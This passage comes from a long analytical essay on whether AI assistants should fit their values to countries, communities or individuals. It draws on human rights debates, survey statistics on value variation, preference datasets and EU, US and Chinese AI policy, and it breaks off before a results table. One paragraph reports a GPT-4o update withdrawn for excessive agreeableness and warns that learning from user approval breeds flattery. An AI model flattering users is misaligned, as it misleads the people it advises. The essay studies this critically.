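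Governments' behaviour suggests that they agree on the most basic rights. The Carnegie Council report notes that states accused of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide seldom admit it, and that those that do rarely defend themselves on cultural grounds. Agreement is weaker on other rights, often because people rank them differently. In Thailand, for instance, reverence for the king comes before free speech, so the law punishes insults to him. A common standard limited to the most basic rights would have firm support but would give little guidance for most conversations with an AI assistant.

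Common human rights standards also protect culture. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) cites Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life. Speakers of a minority language that AI assistants handle badly could appeal to that right. But the right has limits, because cultural freedom must coexist with equality, non-discrimination and respect for human dignity.

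#### Who wrote the rules?

When the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration, most of Africa and much of Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Principles for AI face a similar complaint. *Whose responsibility?* (2026), a review of African perspectives on responsible AI, reports that many scholars see principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy as products of Western individualism presented as universal. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025) says that dignity, too, has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, and that its meaning varies between cultures.

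A rule's origin does not show whether the rule is good or whether people elsewhere can accept it. In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*, Donnelly (2007) defends universal human rights on three grounds: they protect people from similar threats that modern states and markets pose everywhere, states have accepted them in international law, and people with different worldviews can endorse them. Donnelly gives up the claims that all cultures have always had human rights and that these rights rest on one philosophical foundation.

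At the Carnegie workshop, the Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma argued that the sovereign nation-state, like human rights, is a modern import, and that rulers who embrace it while rejecting human rights as foreign are choosing whatever suits them. The same could be said of a government that buys American chips and a Chinese model but calls safeguards for users alien to its culture.

The objection to who writes the rules is stronger when applied to who interprets and revises them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) argues that global AI regulation should draw on regional perspectives. This is an argument for involving more regions in writing the rules, which is compatible with having common rules.

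#### The "Asian values" debate

In the 1990s several Asian governments argued that their societies valued order and the community more than Western societies did, and should therefore be held to a different standard. According to Nickel's *Human Rights* (2020), they wanted less emphasis on fundamental freedoms, democratic participation and, in some cases, women's rights, but did not want to abolish all human rights. They also wanted Western governments to stop criticizing them. Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran pressed for cultural accommodation at a world conference in Vienna in 1993, where Western delegates tended to see their position as an excuse for repression. Under the conference's final declaration, states must bear regional differences in mind but protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems.

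In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied that no set of values separates all the people of Asia, more than half of humanity, from the rest of the world. Asian traditions include defences of freedom as well as order. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted tolerance between sects in the third century BC, and the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. Sen also argued that there was little evidence that authoritarian rule promotes economic growth.

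Sen's historical examples show that a government has no right to speak for "Asian tradition" as though it were unanimous, but they cannot show what most Asians believed in the 1990s. According to the Carnegie Council report, the political scientist Donald Emmerson looked for evidence in World Values Survey data from 1990. Respondents in China, India, Japan and South Korea gave somewhat higher priority to order, and somewhat lower priority to participation and freedom, than respondents in eighteen Western countries. Critics at the workshop objected that the survey made people rank goals they might want together, since it is hard to fight high prices without speaking out.

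Even a large difference would not have proved the governments' case. *The Asian Values Debate and the Moral Synthesis Goals of Comparative Philosophy* notes that some Chinese people favour liberty and democracy while some people in Vermont favour the death penalty. Calling an opponent's view "Western" cuts short an argument that people in the same country are also having with each other.

#### When rights conflict

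Cansu Canca (2019) raises a different objection in *AI & Global Governance*, arguing that the Universal Declaration cannot replace ethics because it does not settle conflicts between rights. AI that diagnoses disease supports the right to life, but building it requires patients' data, which affects their right to privacy. If developers cannot find a way to protect both, the declaration provides no method for weighing privacy against lives. Ethical theories at least offer one. A utilitarian would try to minimize overall harm, while a Kantian would ask what patients' consent requires.

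Canca somewhat understates what human rights law can do. Courts have their own method, the proportionality test, in which they ask whether a restriction on a right serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and causes only proportionate harm. But judges in different countries can apply the test to the same facts and disagree, so a common list of rights will produce different rules for AI in different places, even if every government applies it in good faith.

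### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree on a rule for AI without agreeing on why it is right. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, base their case for international cooperation on two versions of this idea.

In what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, people settle a specific case and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. Members of a hospital committee might all reject a triage system that ignores patients over 80 without discussing whether equality or welfare matters more. What the philosopher John Rawls calls an overlapping consensus is a deeper agreement, in which each group supports the same rules for moral reasons drawn from its own worldview. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues take their main example from the philosopher Charles Taylor.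 Buddhism gives the human agent a much less central place in the cosmos than Western philosophies do, yet both can support the same human rights.

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" argues that agreement matters most for military AI and for systems developed in one region and used in another. It does not call for common rules for everything, and it accepts regional standards in health care, where cultures may weigh trade-offs differently. It also argues that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people suppose. China's Beijing AI Principles, for example, call for respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". But the paper acknowledges that countries may rank the same principles differently in practice, so similar wording is weak evidence of agreement.

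They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that states reached without settling fundamental ethical questions, but this precedent is also weak because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. A similar agreement on AI would do little if it left out the parties it most needed to restrain.

#### Are such norms too thin?

Wong had criticized this approach in 2009, when the debate was about the ethics of information technology. If each culture interprets a shared norm for itself, the norm is "open", and contradictory policies can count as following it. Two governments could both promise that AI will respect family life, yet one could ban assistants from discussing divorce while the other required them to explain it.

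The alternative is to fix the norm's meaning and let each culture supply its own justification. Wong thinks this fails too, whether the justifications are moral or practical. People within a culture disagree about moral justifications. Chinese thought, for example, includes Confucian, Daoist and Zen traditions, and Confucianism has several schools, so it may offer good reasons both for and against a norm. Practical justifications, such as the economic benefits of a freer internet, avoid that problem, but they aren't moral reasons, so a government that ignored them would be incompetent rather than immoral. They also treat economic progress as the highest value, which is itself a cultural assumption. The resulting norm is "thin", with too little moral content to support criticism.

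ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues agree that it would be worrying if a deal rested on reasons with little moral content, or if one culture used practical arguments to force its values on others. They aim for norms that several traditions endorse for substantial moral reasons of their own. Such norms should be more robust, because people who come to doubt one justification still have others.

This answers the charge that the norms must lack moral content. It is a weaker answer to the point about disagreement within cultures, but Wong asks too much there. French Catholics and French atheists disagree about the foundations of morality and still live under the same laws. A consensus can survive some dissent as long as enough people in each tradition find good reasons for the rule. The danger of open norms is more serious, but negotiators can reduce it by agreeing on conduct, such as what an assistant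 must tell someone in danger, instead of on words like "respect".

Wong would rather look for shared values, such as human flourishing, and use them to settle disputes about norms. But flourishing needs even more interpretation than a rule does. A conservative priest and a divorce lawyer may both want a woman to flourish but disagree about whether she should leave her husband.

#### Dialogue or a minimal contract

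Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, takes up Wong's criticism of the human rights approach. Coeckelbergh points out that cultures which put the community first may not see individual rights as the basis of AI ethics, and prefers to look for common ground through continuing dialogue between cultures. Rights could be part of the result, alongside other values. On this view, cultural variety is an advantage, because nobody yet knows how best to live with AI and each tradition may notice something that others miss.

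However, Coeckelbergh doubts that such a dialogue can succeed amid nationalism, war and talk of an AI arms race. The fallback is an argument based on Thomas Hobbes, a seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people accept government to escape conflict. Likewise, states could accept a few rules for AI because all would be worse off without any. Coeckelbergh suggests combining this argument with the moral one.

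The fallback rests on the kind of practical reason that Wong distrusts, and a state that accepts a rule only for its own benefit will drop it when the benefit ends. It also works only for some issues. States have a mutual interest in preventing an accidental war between automated weapons, but they gain much less from promising each other that their AI assistants will treat wives fairly. A common standard for such cases has to rest on moral agreement.

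### What a common floor would mean for the divorce case

Suppose the woman adds that her husband hits her. Her family and most of her neighbours think a wife should stay. The law lets a husband divorce at will but requires a wife to persuade a court to grant a divorce. The table shows one way to apply a human rights floor to the assistant's answer.

| Part of the answer | What the floor fixes | What it leaves open |
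|---|---|---|
| Safety | The assistant tells her how to get protection, whatever local people think of wives who leave | Whether she should first turn to a relative, a religious leader or a shelter |
| Law | It explains her legal options accurately and does not present the unequal rules as fair | Whether the country should allow divorce at all |
| Equality | It does not tell her to put up with treatment that it would tell a husband to escape | How a couple should divide duties that both accept |
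| Moral advice | It does not tell her that she must accept violence | How much weight to give her vows, her children and her family's reputation |

The entry on whether to allow divorce may surprise readers who think of divorce as a basic right. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration gives men and women "equal rights as to marriage, during marriage and at its dissolution", but does not say that couples must be able to divorce. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to marry did not include a right to divorce. A country could therefore forbid divorce to both spouses without breaching the common standard as the court understood it, but the law in the example breaches it by making divorce easier for husbands than for wives.

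The rule on safety is a good candidate for an overlapping consensus. A Catholic who rejects divorce can point to canon law, which allows a spouse in grave danger to leave the shared home. A Muslim can cite the Quran's instruction that husbands should either keep their wives honourably or release them with kindness. A secular liberal will appeal to the woman's right to decide for herself. They disagree about what marriage is, but each has a moral reason to want the assistant to tell her where she can be safe.

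Equality between spouses is more contested. Many states that joined the UN's main treaty on women's rights entered reservations to its article on marriage and the family, often on religious grounds. Cao, writing in a law journal, opposes such cultural exceptions because they undermine the principle of human rights and particularly harm women. Supporters of a floor face an uncomfortable choice between leaving equality out to keep broad agreement and including it knowing that some governments will call it an imposition. The earlier argument about tolerance favours including it, since a woman's claim to run her own life is as good as her country's claim to run its own affairs.

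Other difficulties would remain even if every government accepted the floor. Suppose her messages suggest that the children are in danger too. Alerting the authorities might protect them, but it would betray her confidence, and in some places the police would send her home. Her privacy and safety then conflict with the children's safety, which is Canca's problem in a domestic setting. The floor rules out ignoring any of these interests but does not rank them.

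If the marriage is unhappy but not violent, the common minimum standards leave most of the answer open. A developer could have the AI follow the country's average view of divorce. It could also have the AI ask the woman what her marriage, faith and family mean to her.

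## The case for fitting AI to people and communities instead of countries

If the AI asked the woman about her marriage, faith and family, it could fit its answer to her rather than to her country. Supporters of this approach think the country is the wrong unit, because most disagreement about values is within countries. Two neighbours in Lyon may disagree about divorce far more than the average French person disagrees with the average Brazilian.

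The moral claim behind this position is that a private adviser works for the person who asked, so that person's values come before those of their compatriots. This would hold even if 95% of the woman's compatriots opposed divorce. The position also makes a factual claim, which researchers can test with survey data, that advice fitted to a country would often be wrong for the people in it.

### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

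The usual measure is the between-country share, the part of all variation in people's answers that comes from differences between country averages. It is 100% if everyone within each country gives the same answer but countries differ, and 0% if every country has the same average.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed surveys of students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. On average, country explained only 2–12% of the variation in individuals' values, according to the summary in Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. People almost everywhere gave high priority to values connected with autonomy,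 relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed to be shared within cultures. That exception matters for the eldest child with the job offer abroad, because Schwartz counts honouring one's parents as a form of conformity.

The share of variation that lies between countries is larger for some subjects. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions from the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey. It averaged 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for both migration and corruption, 13% for economic values and 9% for science and technology. The importance people attach to family hardly varied by country. No question reached 50%, so even on sexuality people differ more within countries than between them.

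Countries differ little on abstract values and much more on sexuality, possibly because people share values but apply them differently. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which a given value mattered. The behaviours they named differed between countries, but participants in a second study could still match behaviours from another country to the values behind them. Hanel and colleagues also cite research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. An assistant for Turkey might therefore need information about what Turks count as equal treatment more than a different list of basic values.

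### What a small share means for two people

Suppose researchers score everyone in the world on respect for tradition, and 10% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) lies between countries. If the total variance is 1, 0.10 lies between countries and 0.90 within them. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 0.32 for country averages and 0.95 for people inside a country.

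Now take two countries, one of them one between-country standard deviation above the world average and the other one below it. If scores inside each country follow a bell curve, we can work out how often a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one:

1. The two averages are 2 × 0.316 = 0.63 apart.
2. The gap between the two people is therefore 0.63 on average. Its variance is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, which makes its standard deviation 1.34.
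3. The person from the higher country wins whenever the gap is above zero. Zero lies 0.63 / 1.34 = 0.47 standard deviations below the average gap, and 68% of a bell curve lies above that point.

Someone who guessed by country which of two people, one from each country, respects tradition more would be right 68% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. These two countries differ more than most pairs do. For two countries picked at random, the guess would be right about 60% of the time.

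The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The last column shows how much the two countries' bell curves overlap.

| Between-country share | Where researchers found it | Person from the higher country scores higher | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Basic values, low end | 58% | 89% |
| 10% | (The example) | 68% | 74% |
| 12% | Basic values, high end | 70% | 71% |
| 26% | Religion | 80% | 55% |
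| 31% | Sexuality | 83% | 50% |

Real surveys show similar overlaps. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared 60 countries pair by pair, and compared groups by sex, age, education, income and religion. On average, the answers of two groups overlapped by more than 90%. Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, by a margin psychologists would call medium-sized, yet the two sets of answers overlap by 80%. India and Libya differed most on that question, with an overlap of 42%, although people in both countries mostly trusted science.

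Some questions divide countries much more sharply. The figures given earlier on care for parents imply that, if Chinese and German respondents were paired at random, the Chinese respondent would agree with the duty more strongly in about 75% of pairs and less strongly in only 5%, with both giving the same answer in the rest. On this question, a user's country is a good basis for a first guess at their view.

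Survey shares also understate how much countries matter, because people misread questions, answer carelessly or change their minds from week to week. This noise adds to the variation within countries but mostly cancels out in a country's average. If 40 of the 90 points of within-country variation in the example were noise, the true share would be 10 out of 60, or 17%, and the guess by country would be right 74% of the time. Even after this substantial correction, most of the disagreement would still be within countries.

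### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson published the classic example in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53). But individual immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than the native-born (a correlation of +0.12). The state figures showed the opposite because immigrants tended to settle in states where most of the native-born could read.

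An AI developer makes a simple version of this mistake by assuming that a user holds the average view of their country. A less obvious version is to assume that a pattern among countries also holds among the people within them. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, countries that stress religion also tend to stress deference to authority, but a devout user in one of those countries may not be deferential, just as many dissidents have been devout. To infer a user's politics from their religious devotion, an assistant would need evidence about individuals, preferably about that user.

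National averages are still informative even though individuals within a country vary. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Welzel, Akaliyski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes research on how culture shapes individual minds from research on how societies differ. A country's average view of divorce may be a poor guide to one woman's opinion but still help to explain the country's divorce law, or what her neighbours will say to her.

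Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend the nation as the natural unit for studying culture. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that keeps individuals and subcultures in orbit around a central tendency. In World Values Survey data, they found that nations capture most of the variation in cultural values between towns and regions, and that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain almost nothing more.

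The result about towns is partly an effect of averaging. Averaging a thousand people's answers removes nearly all the differences between individuals, whether they come from careless answers or deep convictions. A town split evenly over abortion has a moderate average, even though it may have few moderates. An adviser who speaks to residents one at a time needs the information that averaging removes. But the result about ethnic and religious groups seriously weakens the case for replacing countries with communities, because it suggests that these communities may be no better than countries as units.

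Evidence from American politics also supports fitting AI to countries. *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* (Garcia-Rada and Norton, 2020) used a 2013 survey that asked people in 39 countries whether eight things, including abortion, divorce and gambling, were morally acceptable. Democrats' and Republicans' answers overlapped by 81% on average, and by 77% on divorce. About 70% of all pairs of countries were further apart than the two parties. On abortion and extramarital affairs, however, most pairs of countries were closer than the parties were.

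So a famous division inside one country can be smaller than the usual gap between countries. But these figures compare groups, so they leave out disagreement among members of the same party. The data are also from 2013, and disagreement within countries can change. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that it rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend.

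### Country compared with fifteen other facts about a person

Wightman and colleagues studied the narrower question of how closely each person's answers match an AI model's, and what predicts the match. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions. They put each question to each model twenty times, in English, and used its most common answer. After dropping eight questions that at least one model would not answer, they scored each respondent from 0 to 1 on closeness to each model.

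They then tried to predict these scores from the respondent's country, from fifteen social characteristics such as education, income, religion and age, and from both together. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model. For every model, this was about as much as the fifteen characteristics combined explained, or more. Country and characteristics together explained 28% to 43%.

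The models matched people in Sweden best and people in Bulgaria worst, with a gap of 0.09 between them. The widest gap between social groups was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Countries differ in how many graduates, pensioners or churchgoers they have, so Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country the same social mix. The gaps between countries hardly shrank.

This result is a problem for people who think countries are a distraction, but it depends on the questions. On the survey's 21 Schwartz questions about basic values, country explained much less for most of the models. The full set also asks about gay rights, climate change and European integration, where a country's politics and media probably influence the answers. Fischer and Schwartz's low figures for basic values and the higher ones for religion and sexuality fit this pattern.

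The scores measure how far a person's answers are from the model's, not what the person values. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, people who answer 2 and 8 get the same score despite disagreeing sharply. Variation in the scores therefore cannot settle how much values vary between countries. The sample is also European, so it leaves out some of the world's largest differences.

Even with sixteen facts about each person, Wightman and colleagues could not explain 57% to 72% of the variation in how well people matched a model. Some of the remainder is noise, but much of it may come from experiences and convictions that census categories don't record. They also found that the social characteristics had largely similar effects across Europe, so a developer who made an assistant serve religious or poorer users better in one country would probably improve it for similar users elsewhere.

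### Learning from individuals, communities and conversations

Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings of their answers, pooling the ratings so that one model learns what raters prefer on average. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each rating to the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first described themselves and what they wanted from an assistant. They then had about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated competing replies. A developer can use the data to train a model to predict what a particular person would prefer, or to check whose preferences the average fails to reflect.

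Participants had about five conversations each on average, which is not much to learn a person's values from. They also wrote almost entirely in English, so the data includes no one who uses AI only in Swahili or Khmer.

Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released with colleagues in 2025, is a larger dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Before collecting it, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. When a model's replies are so alike, it is hard to learn people's values from the ones they choose. Suppose four candidate replies to the eldest child all recommend a careful list of pros and cons. A rater who thinks the child must stay at home can only pick the best-written list, which reveals nothing about the rater's values. The researchers therefore prompted a model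 to produce replies that expressed different values. With this data, a developer can look for groups of people with similar preferences, including groups that cross borders.

A person can also disagree with the average view in their community. The woman's congregation may oppose divorce more strongly than her country does. Fitting AI to communities therefore respects her values only if she can choose which community counts, or choose none. If a state selected the official communities and their spokespeople, the problem with national values would recur within each community.

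*Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) proposes starting from conversations with users instead of a dataset. It argues that developers should find out which human values matter for each system, then let users shape how the system follows them. The same person may want different things from an AI therapist, a translator and a military system, and a general survey of values cannot show these differences.

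Their experiment supports this idea only indirectly. They told GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India, and compared its answers with survey results on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For India, the score was 0.58 when the model picked an option directly, 0.63 when it reasoned first and 0.62 when it wrote longer pieces, such as an editorial. The order was the same for the other countries, but many of the margins of error overlapped. In the longer pieces, 29% to 40% of the answers took no clear side. The form of a request can therefore change how well a model imitates a country, but no real users shaped the answers, which were still compared with national surveys.

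Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (2025) that cultural alignment has meaning only in individual interactions. They work at AI Singapore, which builds SEA-LION. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but a wink is a message, and an observer needs context to tell them apart. "My parents want me home" could similarly be a complaint, a boast or a plea for permission to leave, depending on the rest of the conversation. They want researchers to study real conversations and ask users from different backgrounds instead of relying on accuracy scores. This would be slow and expensive, and a company deciding whether to release a model next month still needs a test it can run in advance.

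A rough calculation shows that asking a user one relevant question can help predict their view more than knowing their country. If differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in people's views, knowing a user's country reduces the typical prediction error by only 5%. A question whose answer had a correlation of 0.5 with the user's view would reduce it by 13%. For the woman considering divorce, "What would your faith ask of you here?" may well be such a question.

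### What individual tailoring cannot settle

When users don't say what they value, small average differences between countries can matter a great deal in choosing a default. Suppose a public health service must decide whether its chatbot suggests involving the family in medical decisions, and that the people who want this suggestion are those who score above the world average on tradition. In the earlier example of two countries with a between-country share of 10%, they would make up 63% of the higher-scoring country and 37% of the lower-scoring one. Majorities in the two countries would therefore choose opposite defaults, even though their tradition scores overlap by 74%.

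With ten million users in the higher country, the local default would suit 2.6 million more people than the opposite default, but it would still be wrong for 3.7 million. This is a good reason to use a national default where the service has nothing better, and to let patients change it in one step.

Personalization also carries a risk that national defaults avoid, because a system that learns from a user's approval may learn to flatter them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively agreeable. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. That signal pooled many users' ratings, and a system trained on one person's approval would have even fewer checks against flattery. The eldest child might be relieved to hear that they owe their parents nothing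 and rate that answer highly, then regret ten years later that they followed it.

Tailoring could also divide people who have to live together. If the child's assistant stresses freedom and the parents' assistant stresses duty, each side may come to the argument more certain of its position. A developer can reduce this risk by fitting the advice to the user's values while also presenting the facts and the other side's reasons. For example, the assistant could respect the child's wish to leave and also explain what the parents may lose. But to do this well, it needs private details about the family's health, money and religion, some of which concern people who never agreed to share them.

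Kirk and colleagues proposed limits on personalization in another article in 2024. In their scheme, law sets the outer bounds, the company may add restrictions, and users choose freely within those limits. This would fit AI to individuals while keeping the common floor described earlier. The woman could ask for advice grounded in her faith, but her husband could not set up an assistant that told her to put up with violence.

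Some decisions have to follow one rule for everyone. A hospital with one free bed cannot rank two patients by each patient's own view of fairness. A court that used AI to advise on sentences could not use a more lenient system for defendants who believe in mercy, and a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up for its readers. The people affected need a fair way to choose the common rule. That rule does not always have to be national, since a hospital can consult its patients and a city can consult its residents. But for courts, taxes and most public benefits, a national government usually sets the rule, and it also binds people who disagree with it.

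## Whether national AI policies reflect what the public values

Governments often say their AI rules express national values. If they are right, a company that obeys a country's AI law is also, roughly speaking, respecting its people. This is step 2 of the argument for national fit, and it can mean two things.

Saying that national AI policies reflect public values can mean that each country's policy matches what most of its people want. It can also mean that policies track opinion, so that a country with a more cautious public has a more cautious law. Policies can track opinion without matching it. Suppose Germans and Americans both want strict rules, Germans slightly more so, and both governments pass weak ones, with Germany's slightly stronger. The policies then track the difference in opinion between the two countries, but neither public gets the strict rules it wants.

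To check whether a policy matches public opinion, researchers can ask people what they want and compare the answers with the law. Testing whether policy tracks opinion across countries is harder, because countries differ in much besides values. If people in rich countries worry more about AI, and rich countries also have more officials to write rules, then worry and regulation will go together even if officials ignore public opinion. If policy does track opinion, then among countries with similar wealth, similar political systems and AI industries of similar size, those whose people care more about safety should still have stricter rules. A regression that predicts the strictness of policy from opinion and these other factors should give opinion a positive coefficient. Even this test could understate the influence of values, since a people's values may have helped to create its political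 system.

### The EU, the United States and China in late 2026

The EU has the broadest AI law of the three. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, requires transparency for some others and leaves the rest alone. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties for these were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Employers that use AI to sift job applications therefore have sixteen more months to prepare. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

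Despite the delay, the original bans and the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, already apply. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the amendment also added restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without consent. Those restrictions took effect on 2 December 2026.

The United States has no comparable federal law, and its AI policy has changed from one president to the next. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* traces these changes. A 2016 report from the Obama administration mentioned national security mostly in passing, while President Trump's 2019 order made it central. In 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to reduce AI's "substantial risks". Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and later that year warned the states not to regulate AI.

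Many states ignored the warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

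China combines an industrial strategy with binding rules. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rules from 2023 make companies that offer generative AI responsible for its output, which must respect "core socialist values". (A later section covers rules on what models may say.) China has since required labels on AI-generated content. Draft rules from December 2025 would require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and to have a person take over if a user mentions suicide.

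### The best case that policy follows values

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the best-known account of these differences, the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the American model of technology regulation as driven by the market, the Chinese by the state and the European by rights. The models seem to fit the common beliefs that Americans distrust government, that the Chinese value order, and that Europeans remember what dictatorships did with files on their citizens.

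But commentators can easily match three policies to three cultures after the fact. If the United States had passed the world's strictest privacy law, they could have credited American individualism. To test the link convincingly, researchers have to specify in advance which policies a country's values rule out.

Stephen Cory Robinson (2020) analysed Nordic AI strategies, found that they stress trust, transparency and openness, and connected these themes with Nordic culture. The explanation is plausible, since surveys find unusually high trust in the Nordic countries, but AI strategies almost everywhere praise trust and transparency. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, for example, call for trustworthiness and recommend more transparency. To show that Nordic values made a difference, a study would need to find something in Nordic strategies that is missing from those of rich countries with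 less trusting publics.

In a wider comparison, Brookings' *WEIRD AI* examined the national AI plans of 34 countries and recorded how fully each plan dealt with data management, algorithms, governance, research, education and the reform of public services. It also classed each country as high or low on how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic it was. It then looked for combinations of these traits that went with strong or weak provisions.

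The most striking result was a contrast between East and West. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, a mix of democracies and non-democracies, all had little in their plans about managing algorithms. Most of them also had little on AI governance. Brookings concluded that the East was building up research with few safeguards, while the West was doing nearly the reverse.

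The rest of the results fit the claim poorly. Among the fifteen countries that were high on all five traits, the plans of Australia, Britain and the United States were strong on data management, while those of Canada, Germany and Sweden were not. The only group consistently strong on algorithms and governance was Mexico, Serbia and Uruguay. Brookings says it had expected to find more in common and suggests that countries were still working out what to do.

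The method also has two problems. First, years of schooling, industrial output and wealth are not values, so even a clear pattern would not have shown that values were responsible. Second, a plan is only a statement of intent. Around early 2023, Brookings described the Eastern approach as "all gas, no brakes", but China brought in binding rules for generative AI later that year.

### Why readiness for AI is not AI policy

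A statistical study of 61 countries appears to offer stronger support. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions with their scores on the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights. More individualist countries tended to score higher on readiness (a correlation of 0.55), as did countries with a longer-term orientation (0.47). Countries that are more accepting of unequal power tended to score lower (−0.38), as did those that dislike uncertainty more (−0.31). Masculinity and indulgence had no clear correlation with readiness.

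When Komatsu and colleagues put all six dimensions into one regression, the dimensions accounted for 55% of the variation in readiness, and only individualism and long-term orientation remained significant. Ten more points on individualism went with about 2.2 more points on the readiness index, which runs from 0 to 100, and ten more points on long-term orientation went with 2.7 more.

These figures are almost no evidence of whether policy follows values. The index combines 40 indicators of a country's government, technology sector, data and infrastructure to estimate how well prepared the government is to use AI in public services. It does not measure what the government has decided to do. A government that banned facial recognition by the police could get the same score as one that installed it on every street, if their ministries, companies and networks were equally good.

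The study also leaves out wealth. Rich countries can pay for data centres and engineers, and they tend to be more individualist, so wealth could explain the whole correlation between individualism and readiness. Komatsu and colleagues describe their results as associations and recommend that later work include GDP.

The index reveals little about policy, as its two top-scoring countries illustrate. The United States scored 87 and Singapore 84, though their cultures differ sharply. The United States is extremely individualist (91 out of 100) with a low long-term orientation (26), while Singapore scores 20 and 72. In the regression, individualism adds about 20 points for the United States and 4 for Singapore, while long-term orientation adds about 7 and 20, so the totals are nearly equal. Komatsu and colleagues describe American AI development as decentralized and led by entrepreneurs, and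 Singapore's as planned and led by the state. Because the two countries score almost the same, the readiness scores can't be used to test whether culture explains that difference.

### What people in seven countries want from AI regulation

Asking people about regulation itself is a better test. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did so for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each country's sample included at least 2,000 people from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

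They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each group described the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- their purpose, which was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation in AI;
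- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms;
- whether the rules would be national or international.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a proposal. (The next section explains how such estimates work.)

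Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features mattered much less. People preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each.

People's preference for safety was nearly the same for work, policing and war. For work, they had no clear preference between government and companies. For war, their preference for international rules rose to 5 points, which makes sense because one country's weapons threaten others.

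The table gives the results by country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and "n.s." means the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

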